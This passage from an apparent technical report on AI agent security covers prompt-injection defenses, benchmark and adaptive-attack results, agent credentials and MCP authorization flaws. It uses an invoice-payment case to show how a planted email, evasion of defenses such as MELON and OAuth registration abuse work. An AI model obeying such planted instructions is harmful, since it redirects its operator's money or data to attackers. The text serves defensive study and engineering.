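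| What carries the signature | What a valid signature shows | Effect on the call to account 20449078 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Dana's key signed this text | None, because the request names no account |
| The request and every prompt derived from it | The chain leads back to Dana, and permissions have not grown | Stops the call only if a policy restricts recipients |
| The model's tool call | This model issued this call, and nobody changed it | None, because the signature on the wrong call is valid |
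| The exact payment, with its arguments | The key's holder approved this payment | Stops the call, provided the signed account number is right |

### Training, marking and filtering

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Developers have spent years trying to make models separate instructions from data, and if they succeeded completely, a planted instruction would have no effect. They use three main methods, often together.

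Instruction hierarchy training ranks the sources of text, usually with system instructions first, the user's request next and tool results last. The developer trains the model on examples where the sources conflict, such as a web page asking for a password that the system instructions say to keep secret, and rewards it for following the higher-ranked source. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's October 2026 figures on how well this works. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override the hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect injections. The planted email is an indirect injection, and almost 3% of those succeeded.

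Developers can also mark the input so the model can more easily learn to tell trusted text from untrusted text. In spotlighting, a technique introduced in 2024, developers separate the two with special markers and tell the model how to treat them. Microsoft still uses it to isolate untrusted input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

*StruQ* (2024) goes further by changing both the input format and the model. It puts the instruction and the data in separate sections of a query. For example, the instruction might ask whether an email is trying to sell something, and the data would be the email. Software removes the section markers from the data so that an outsider cannot forge an instruction section. The developer then trains the model to follow only instructions in the genuine instruction section. *Attack and defense techniques in large language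 models* (2025), a survey, reports that StruQ cut the success rate of manually written attacks to below 2%. Against GCG, an automated method that searches for effective strings of characters, StruQ cut the rate from 97% to 58%.

The filter in StruQ is ordinary software and can reliably remove a known marker, but it cannot remove every sentence that a model might read as an instruction. Separating those sentences from real instructions still depends on training.

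An injection classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as safe or suspicious before the main model reads it, or checks the main model's output afterwards. Companies can add one easily because the main model doesn't have to change. But the classifier has to recognize an attack from the text, often without information about the business involved. A supplier's honest notice of a new bank account and a fraudster's false one can be identical word for word. A classifier that has only the text must then either block both notices, which obstructs ordinary work, or let the fraud through.

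The problem in Dana's case would remain even if instructions were perfectly separated from data. An assistant that never obeyed an email would still have to use emails as information, because the operator wants it to act on disputes and credit notes. It could therefore take the sentence about Northfield's new account as a fact about the supplier and use that account in the payment call. To prevent this, the operator must decide which source may supply account numbers, and a system outside the model must enforce that decision by tracking where data came from.

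### What AgentDojo measures

Many researchers measure how often such defenses fail using *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). This test environment simulates four settings in which an agent reads and changes data: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks and attacker goals. In the bank, for instance, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

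The environment combines every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The bank's 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals give 144 combinations, and the first version had 629 across all four settings. For each combination, the software inserts the attacker's text where the agent will read it during its task, then runs the agent.

Afterwards, fixed program code inspects the state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might mislead the judge as well. They report three measurements:

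- the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- the share in which the attacker achieves his goal

The first two matter because an agent that refuses to read any email would resist injection but would be useless for Dana's work. In the original 2024 tests, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a detector was added. Those models are now obsolete. The environment has continued to grow, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations.

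AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks, although its designers intended others to add new ones. A defense that blocks the supplied attacks may be tuned to their wording. In that case, its score is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who rewrites an attack after seeing it fail.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

For *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations designed attacks against each of 12 published defenses. Ten of the defenses addressed prompt injection, and two addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers.

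In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed some planted text, ran it against the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better version. In the search attack, one language model wrote the variations and another rated their progress from 1 to 10. Other attacks trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, calculated changes from the target model's internal values, or relied on people.

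| Defense | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Separates instruction and data, and trains the model on the format | Every tested case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
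| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a test task with a secret key | Every tested case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. The successful texts often looked ordinary. One got past the Protect AI classifier by presenting a file deletion as a new company policy for recording calendar changes. Another, used against StruQ, imitated a system instruction in plain language, which a filter for special markers would not remove.

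Data Sentinel and MELON, like the "copper lantern" phrase, depend on the attacker not knowing something. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarize the tool results, and treats any tool call that occurs in both runs as a sign of injection. An attacker who knew this added a sentence telling the model to ignore the planted instructions when it was summarizing a file, so the harmful call occurred only in the real run.

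Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. The participants beat every challenge, although most submissions failed. Against Spotlighting, for example, 43.7% of submissions succeeded when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but less than 1% did when it used GPT-5 mini. The model mattered much more there than the defense. These rates are averages over people of very different skill, so they may understate what an expert can do.

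The attackers got more feedback than Dana's outsider does. The search attack received the classifiers' confidence scores, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The outsider sees nothing after sending his email until money arrives. But he can build a similar assistant with the same commercial model, practice on it, and send only the version of the email that worked, much as Khan tested the Cline attack on a copy of the project.

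The study also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which Nasr and colleagues considered less realistic for agents at the time, so its percentages are not estimates of payment fraud. The study does show that a defense that works well against known attacks can fail against attacks designed to beat it. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are considerably harder to hijack.

### Test results from 2026

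The best recent results come from an indirect-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Claude Opus 5's system card, the developer's technical report on the model. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% within 15 attempts for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

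The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in its own software and recorded no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. That is impressive for a task that exposes the agent to arbitrary web pages, but the result covers only those scenarios and the attacks Anthropic tried in them.

Gray Swan later began publishing results for many developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first at resisting injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan's list of changes mentions version 2.0 of the benchmark in December 2026, so the July figures for Opus 5 may come from an easier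 or harder set of tests.

The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card, which separates results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards, meaning the protections Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model and test | Safeguards | Attempts | Attacker's success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Off | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
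| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | Not stated | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |

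Most attackers eventually succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it worked through the windows and buttons of a graphical interface, even with the safeguards on. An operator who saw only the coding result might wrongly conclude that the model was immune. Comparing developers is even harder because each publishes different tests. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for four companies' models and found, for instance, that Anthropic used Gray Swan's attacks and its own browser scenarios for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI used an internal test of connected services for GPT-5.5.

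Agents look less secure in open contests than in the best benchmark scores. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organized a contest on indirect injection with several AI companies and the British and American government AI testing institutes. Attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that some attacks succeeded against every model. The security company PromptArmor claims that attacks in its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, succeeded even on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the strongest models in Gray Swan's tracker.

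Model-level defenses have therefore improved enough to matter in practice, and models with these defenses don't obey every command they read. But none of these results contradicts the third premise, because none demonstrates a boundary that holds reliably against whatever an outsider writes.

### The effect of repeated attempts

A small chance per attempt can become a large chance overall. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

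P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92%. An attacker would have better than even odds after 139 attempts. Five hundred emails cost very little to send, and the attacker can spread them across many companies that use similar assistants.

Readers can check the formula against published results for several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Opus 4.5, and the other results come from the tests described above.

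| Model | Measured at 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and by a wide margin when there are many attempts. One likely reason is that it uses an average success rate, which ignores differences between scenarios. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time in one of a benchmark's ten scenarios and never in the other nine. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 40% after ten attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the weak scenario within ten attempts and never in the others,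 so the actual average is about 10%.

The average is reassuring for a company whose agent resembles the nine strong scenarios, but it understates the risk if the agent resembles the weak one. The company usually won't know which applies, and an attacker can look for the weak scenario.

Attempts can also depend on each other, since an attacker may learn from each failure. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate rose from 3.6% with single messages to 16.2% when attackers could continue the conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 2.7% to 24.7% with GPT-5.4. Those attackers talked to the model directly, so the figures illustrate the value of adapting but don't give a success rate for planted emails.

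If the outsider sends the same email to 500 companies that use the same assistant, it may work at nearly all of them or nearly none. The chance of at least one success is then much lower than 92%, but a success would affect many companies at once. The expected number of successes is still *np*, or 2.5 for 500 attempts at 0.5%, because that calculation doesn't require independence.

### When a low rate is good enough

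Any ordinary credential could be guessed, so the first premise can't require absolute certainty. A thief has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit PIN on the first try. Banks accept that risk because the card locks after a few wrong attempts, and three attempts raise the thief's chance to only three in 10,000. Cryptographic keys don't need such a limit, because a trillion random guesses at a 128-bit key would have less than one chance in a trillion trillion of finding it.

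Resistance to prompt injection is more like a PIN, but usually without a lockout after failed attempts. When the assistant ignores an instruction planted in an email, it simply carries on, so nothing records the failed attempt. A classifier that detected only some attempts could still help, because the harness could then stop reading messages from that sender or ask a person to look. This would limit an attacker with one address more than an attacker with thousands.

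Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. If the accounts assistant only sorted mail into folders, 2.5 mistakes for every 500 attacks would be a minor nuisance, and Dana could move the misplaced messages. If each success redirected a payment of €8,200, the expected loss from 500 attacks would be €20,500, and the outsider could target larger invoices. PYMNTS describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker in Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk.

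A low rate of successful attacks is therefore often acceptable for an agent whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, or whose output a person reads before it is acted on. A bank transfer to a stranger is hard to recover, so Dana's company needs a check that works even when the model treats the email as genuine. A resistant model is still valuable there because it leaves fewer attacks for that check to catch.

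## How an agent proves who it is

Suppose the payment provider lets the accounts assistant pay invoices of up to €10,000 and a reporting agent at the same company only read past payments. The provider can apply those limits only if it can distinguish the two agents from each other and from a stranger's program that holds a copied token.

An agent's identity is a name that an organization assigns to one agent, backed by evidence that other programs cannot produce. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, tells companies to keep this identity separate from those of employees and ordinary service accounts.

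Dana's identity isn't enough to identify the agent, because she may use several agents and the assistant may work for ten of her colleagues. Tokens can include both the user's name and the agent's, but the agent still needs a name of its own.

The model's name doesn't identify an agent either. Thousands of companies may run agents on the same Claude model, and Dana's company could change the assistant's model next month without changing its job or permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI treats the model version as an attribute to record alongside the identity. The version matters for security because the agent's credentials still work if an attacker swaps the approved model for another.

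Nor can the provider rely on the name in an MCP message's `clientInfo` field, which the client writes itself.

### Whose account the agent uses

Dana could give the assistant her password, or run it on her laptop under her own account. This is already common because it is the quickest way to get an agent working, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo that draws on public comments on the agency's concept paper. The post calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts".

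The main objection to letting the assistant use Dana's login is the loss of accountability. If the assistant pays the wrong account, the provider's log records the payment as Dana's, and neither she nor the company can prove whether she made it. This is especially serious in finance and health care, which depend on records that stop people from denying their own transactions. The assistant can also do anything else Dana's account allows, which may include adding new suppliers.

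If the assistant uses a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, its actions aren't logged under Dana's name. But companies often share one service account among several programs. If the assistant, a nightly export and a reporting tool all log in as `finance-automation`, the account needs every permission that any of them needs, and the log doesn't show which one acted. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example close to Dana's case. Planted text leads an invoice agent to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account.

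The third arrangement gives each agent its own identity. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes this for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Every agent and every class of tool server gets a separate account, with short-lived tokens that each work at only one destination. The cloud provider's log can then record which agent took each action.

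| Arrangement | What the provider's log shows | What the agent can do | How the company cuts it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's login | Dana made the payment | Everything Dana can do | Change Dana's password and end her sessions |
| Shared service account | Some finance program made the payment | Everything any of the programs needs | Disable the account, which stops the other programs too |
| The agent's own identity | The accounts assistant made the payment | Only what the company grants to this agent | Disable this agent |

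Separate identities take more work, because the company has to register each agent, review its access and remove it at retirement. They also don't determine whose rights apply to a call. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) points out that one tool server may have to serve both an employee, whose calls should run with her own rights, and an unattended program, which needs a service account.

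### What a thief gains from each credential

An agent proves its identity with a credential. The main kinds differ in what somebody can do with a stolen copy.

A static API key is a long random string that a service issues once and the client sends with every request. It usually works until someone revokes it. NIST objects that such a key doesn't prove identity, since any person or program that has it can use it, and that it typically gives access to all of a service's functions. Developers also tend to leave keys in configuration files and logs, where a thief can find them.

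Like an API key, a bearer token works for whoever holds it, but it can carry limits. Many agents get their tokens through OAuth, a common framework for giving an application limited access to an account without the account's password. A token can, for example, expire after ten minutes, permit only certain operations and work only at one service, such as a payment provider. Someone who steals it can perform only those operations at that service, and only until it expires. A bearer token that lasts a year is little safer than an API key.

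Proof of possession makes a copied token useless without a private key. The OAuth version is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which works like this:

1. The harness generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key. The authorization server, which issues tokens, puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
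3. For each call, the harness signs a fresh proof that states the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The payment server checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and refuses an old proof. It can also refuse a number it has already seen.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't create the DPoP proof needed for a new call. But DPoP doesn't sign the request body, so it relies on TLS to protect the account number in transit.

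With mutual TLS, the harness proves its identity while setting up the connection. It presents its own certificate and signs part of the handshake with the matching private key, just as the server does in ordinary HTTPS. Certificates are public, so a thief needs the private key to impersonate the harness. A stolen key works only until the certificate expires or the company revokes it, so a one-hour certificate limits the misuse to an hour at most.

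| Credential | What the payment server checks | What a thief gains from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The string matches one on file | Usually broad access until someone revokes the key |
| Bearer token | The token is genuine, current and meant for this server | The token's permissions until it expires |
| Token with DPoP | The sender also holds the token's private key | Nothing from the token alone |
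| Mutual TLS with a short-lived certificate | The sender holds the certificate's private key | Nothing from the certificate alone |

The last two are close in strength, and the difference depends mostly on how well a company protects its keys. If a private key is stored in the same folder as the token, someone who steals the token will probably get the key too. Special hardware can sign messages without releasing the key, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends it for powerful agents with access to sensitive systems. For other agents, the Coalition prefers short-lived credentials as the default and would limit static keys to old or low-risk uses. But an intruder who controls the running harness can make it sign messages without copying any key.

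### How SPIFFE issues a workload identity

If the assistant needs a stored password to fetch its first short-lived certificate, the company has only replaced one secret with another. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an open standard older than today's AI agents, avoids the stored password by having the platform that runs a program confirm the program's identity.

A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address. The accounts assistant's identity might be `spiffe://company.example/finance/accounts-assistant`, where `company.example` is the trust domain, the organization or system that issues the name. The document that carries the identity, called an SVID, can be either a signed token or a certificate of the same general type that websites use.

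*Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes how SPIRE, the reference implementation, issues these documents. SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on each machine. (The software's own name for the helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)

1. An administrator writes a rule that links a SPIFFE name to a program's expected properties, such as its Kubernetes account.
2. The helper proves to the central server which machine it is running on.
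3. The harness asks the helper for an identity through an interface on that machine. It sends no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system, Kubernetes or the container software which program made the request, and compares the answer with the rule.
5. If they match, the harness receives a private key and a short-lived certificate containing its SPIFFE name. The helper supplies a new certificate before the old one expires.

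The local interface is designed to accept requests without a credential. This is safe only because the helper serves programs on its own machine and can query the platform about them.

When the harness calls the payment server over mutual TLS, the server checks that an authority it recognizes for `company.example` issued the harness's certificate, that the certificate is current, and that the harness holds the private key. The server then reads the SPIFFE name and looks up what that agent may do. As *Federating Trust Perimeters* notes, permission requires a policy engine or credential separate from SPIFFE.

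The payment provider is another company, so it would have to agree in advance to recognize the authority for Dana's company. It may prefer OAuth tokens. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the method for presenting a SPIFFE identity to an OAuth server was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes most internet standards. But according to *AI Identity* (2026), the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with OAuth and newer IETF work in production.

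*AIP* (2026), which proposes a competing protocol, argues that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents, and that a SPIFFE identity used for an MCP call doesn't carry over to A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Any delay in issuing certificates matters little for an accounts assistant that runs all week, but it could matter for a system that starts a new agent for every small task.

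A more general limit is that SPIFFE identifies running programs. If one harness process runs five agents, all five share a SPIFFE name unless the company separates them. The helper also examines the program but not the prompt, so an assistant that has just read the planted email still gets its next certificate on schedule.

### Signing each request

When a company gateway forwards the assistant's call over a second connection, mutual TLS gives the payment provider only the gateway's certificate. The gateway can pass on the assistant's name, but the provider has to trust that the gateway reported it correctly.

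A signature on the request itself can still be checked when the request arrives. RFC 9421, an IETF standard published in 2024, specifies how to sign chosen parts of an HTTP message, such as the method, the address and selected headers. One of those headers can contain a hash of the body. If the gateway changed the account number, the body would no longer match the signed hash.

RFC 9421 doesn't specify whose key to trust. WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity across several systems, is developing a way to establish this for programs. Its Workload Identity Token links a program's name to its public key. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload HTTP-Sig* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) uses RFC 9421 to sign each request with the matching private key, partly because many services communicate over several separate TLS connections. *WIMSE Workload-Proof-Token* (IETF, 2026) instead puts the proof in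 a small signed token valid for one specific request.

None of this is a finished standard yet. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed seven active drafts in April 2026. Both signing drafts were updated in August, and those versions expire in February 2027 unless newer ones replace them or the IETF moves them forward. A company that adopts the drafts now will probably have to change its software later.

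Web Bot Auth applies RFC 9421 to crawlers and agents that visit public websites. The operator publishes its public keys on its domain and the agent signs its requests, so a website can check the signature without registering the agent first. The IETF set up a working group for it in 2025.

Signing the request would reveal if a gateway had altered Dana's payment, but neither that signature nor one on the model's tool call would stop the assistant from sending the wrong account number.

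### Caller identity confusion

A good credential is useless if the tool server doesn't check it. Suppose an administrator connects an MCP server to a payment provider, and the server stores the resulting token. Later, another program on the network sends the server a `send_payment` call. If the server uses its stored token without checking who sent the call, the provider receives a valid request from a known customer and makes the payment.

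Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, named this problem caller identity confusion. The intruder doesn't steal a credential. He only needs to reach a server that somebody else has already authorized. Huang and colleagues found that MCP servers handle authorization in one of three ways:

| Pattern | What the server does | What a second caller can do |
|---|---|---|
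| No authorization | Runs every call it receives | Use any tool |
| Authorization once | Stores the result and reuses it for later calls | Use the access that the first caller obtained |
| Authorization tied to the caller | Requires a new caller to obtain authorization | Nothing without authorization of its own |

Huang and colleagues attribute the second pattern to the way agents work. In an ordinary web application, the software that the user logs in to passes her identity along with each request. An agent's calls come from a model, which cannot reliably carry that identity from one step to the next, so developers ask the user to log in once and then store the result. MCP permits this and doesn't specify who may use the stored login, so the researchers blame the servers' code, not the protocol.

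MCPAuthChecker, a tool built to find out how common the problem is, combines code analysis with live tests. The code analysis first finds the points where an incoming tool call begins to run a function. This is difficult because developers register tools in at least seven ways. From each point, the analysis follows the possible paths to sensitive operations such as running a command, reading a file or contacting another service. It looks for an authorization check on each path and determines whether that check concerns the current caller.

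Reading the code doesn't always show whether a server checks each caller's authorization. For example, a function may check a variable called `authorized` that is still true from somebody else's login. In such cases, MCPAuthChecker runs the server on the researchers' own machine and sends it test calls through a proxy. If a sensitive operation succeeds without an authorization prompt or error, the software treats the existing login as having been enough.

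Huang and colleagues ran this on 6,137 open-source MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and classed 2,846 of them (46.4%) as insecure. Of the 66 projects in their breakdown with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, only 23 were secure.

Some of the insecure servers were obviously dangerous. One passed text from the caller into a Git command, so a caller could use Git's settings to run any command on the machine. Others let any caller control the host computer's mouse and keyboard. Servers for Slack and Amazon's cloud logged in once with powerful credentials and then used them for every caller.

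The 46.4% needs some care. The published breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers, which together with the insecure ones makes 5,400 and leaves 737 of the 6,137 without a stated result. Among the 5,400 the insecure share is nearly 53%. The breakdown also shows that the plain "log in once" pattern accounts for only 242 servers. Far more, 1,639, made some check while running but relied on stored state or applied the check inconsistently, and 1,279 made none. (Some servers count in more than one group.)

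In a hand-checked sample of 100 projects, MCPAuthChecker found 92% of the authorization checks in Python code and 90% in JavaScript and TypeScript. A missed check can make a safe server look insecure. The false positive rates were between 4% and 5%.

The larger uncertainty is whether an attacker could reach these servers. Huang and colleagues analyzed published code and ran it locally, but didn't test any deployed server. About 85% of the projects had 50 stars or fewer, so many may have few users. A server that runs on one person's laptop and accepts messages only from the program that started it has no remote callers to mistake for one another. The same code becomes dangerous when someone puts it on a network. In a separate look at 87 popular MCP projects, the researchers found a rarer but more serious defect in 8 of them, authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

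They recommend tying the token, the caller's identity and the connection together when a session begins, then checking every later call against that session. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so a server following the new version has to check the caller's credential on each request instead. Their sample code also compares a stored client ID with a client name supplied at the start of the session. If the caller chooses that name, the check is no stronger than trusting `clientInfo`, so a real server would need a signed token or a certificate instead.

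### How live MCP servers authenticate callers

Two later studies looked at running servers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 by starting an MCP session with each. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29.00% used a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

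Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations that gave access to nothing sensitive. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in automatic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. MCP servers often let a new client program register itself, because nobody could register every desktop application by hand. Some servers accept a registration from anyone, with any return address.

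An attacker can use this to obtain a genuine token. He registers a client with his own return address and sends Dana a login link for the payment server. The login page is real, so she may well approve. The server then sends the resulting code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. DPoP would not help, because the server would tie the token to the attacker's key.

The 119 servers are not a fair sample of all OAuth servers. The researchers could test only those with automatic registration, and they had to leave out 316 with strict corporate access controls, which are probably better protected.

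Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned for MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 380 of the 414 he tested (91.8%) lacked OAuth. But his scanner excluded servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, so the count misses many well-protected servers. A server without OAuth may also still require a key. In the one scan that separately recorded whether servers required any credential, 106 of 464 (about 23%) let callers use tools without one. Some of the keys he found were predictable or empty.

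Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* examined more than 5,000 open-source servers and found that 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. The 30% that Zhou and colleagues measured may reflect some progress, but they counted running servers while Astrix counted published code, so the figures don't show a trend.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's reach

Dana's harness keeps the payment token out of the prompt, where planted text could lead the model to repeat it. But an agent that can run commands or open files on the same machine may still find the token in a settings file or a log.

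A credential proxy is a separate program that holds the real credentials, ideally on another machine so that they never reach the agent's. The harness sends its call to the proxy without the payment provider's token. The proxy adds the token, forwards the call and returns the result. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends similar gateways, which accept the agent's own credential, apply the company's policy and pass only a narrower credential to the next service.

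The proxy solves the problem of leaks, but if it adds the payment token to any request that arrives, every program that can reach the proxy can make payments. The Slack and Amazon servers that Huang and colleagues examined had this defect, acting as long-lived proxies with powerful access. A proxy that serves a whole company also holds many credentials in one place, so an intruder who breaks into it gets them all.

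A proxy is therefore worth having only if it identifies its callers. It can require a workload certificate from each agent, keep a separate credential for each one, and refuse calls outside that agent's job. The reporting agent could then never trigger the use of the payment token. The accounts assistant could still use it to pay the wrong account, because identifying an agent correctly doesn't stop it from misusing its own access.

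The user can also give a secret away. MCP has a feature called elicitation that lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to ask for a password. Under the protocol, developers should not request sensitive information this way, but Dana would have to notice that the request was improper.

### When a website does not know the agent

Dana's company can register its own agents, issue certificates and forbid employees from sharing passwords. An online shop has no such control over its customers. If Dana gives a shopping assistant her password at home, the shop sees her name, her correct password and perhaps her usual browser. NIST treats this as the harder case because the shop may not be able to tell the agent from Dana.

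The difference between Dana and her agent matters to both her and the shop. The shop may want to let an agent compare prices but ask Dana herself to confirm a large order. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the shop's records list Dana as the buyer.

For unfamiliar agents, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests checking a signed, short-lived credential on each request and granting limited access by default, such as permission to read but not to buy. Web Bot Auth could supply the signature. It lets an honest operator show that a visitor is its agent, but a missing signature doesn't show that the visitor is human, because an agent using a person's password can leave the signature out.

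The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at credentials for agents that a service could link to a particular user. NIST describes this work as in its early phases and argues that people will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is the easy one. Shops make password sharing the easier method if they block every agent that identifies itself but don't notice agents that log in with a customer's password.

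## How an agent shows on whose behalf it acts

A workload certificate can show the payment provider that the accounts assistant sent a call, but not whether the assistant was working for Dana, for one of her colleagues or for nobody. This affects what the provider should allow, since Dana may be authorised to pay invoices of up to €50,000 and a trainee in her department only to view them.

RFC 8693, an OAuth standard published in 2020, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, a user authorizes an agent to act for them under the agent's own identity, and both parties are on record. Under impersonation, the agent appears to be the user, and a service that receives its calls cannot tell them apart. An agent that logs in with a user's password is impersonating that user, even if the user gave it the password willingly.

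Delegation lets the provider apply two sets of limits. A payment goes through only if Dana is allowed to make it and the company also lets the assistant make it.

### The confused deputy

A program that acts for several parties can end up using one party's authority for another's purposes. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about a fault at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

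Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that recorded usage statistics in its own system directory. The operators had therefore given the compiler permission to write to that directory, which also contained the company's billing records. Anyone using the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. He didn't have permission to write to it, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of his and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

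A stricter check of the compiler's identity would not have helped, because the program really was the compiler. Its authority came partly from the operators and partly from the customer, and it had no way to specify which of the two it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply one for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

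Dana's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The outsider has no right to move the company's money, but he can supply an account number, as the customer supplied a file name, and the assistant might use the company's authority to send money to that account.

A version of this problem can also arise with tokens. Suppose the company's login service issues tokens for both the payment server and a server that looks up exchange rates. The assistant sends a genuine token to the exchange-rate server, whose operator then presents it to the payment server. If the payment server checks only that the login service issued the token and that it hasn't expired, it will treat the operator as Dana's assistant.

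Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a related failure, token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards the token it received to another service. That service may treat the token as already checked by the tool server, and its log may show the wrong party as the source of the request. An attacker with a stolen token could also use the tool server as a relay.

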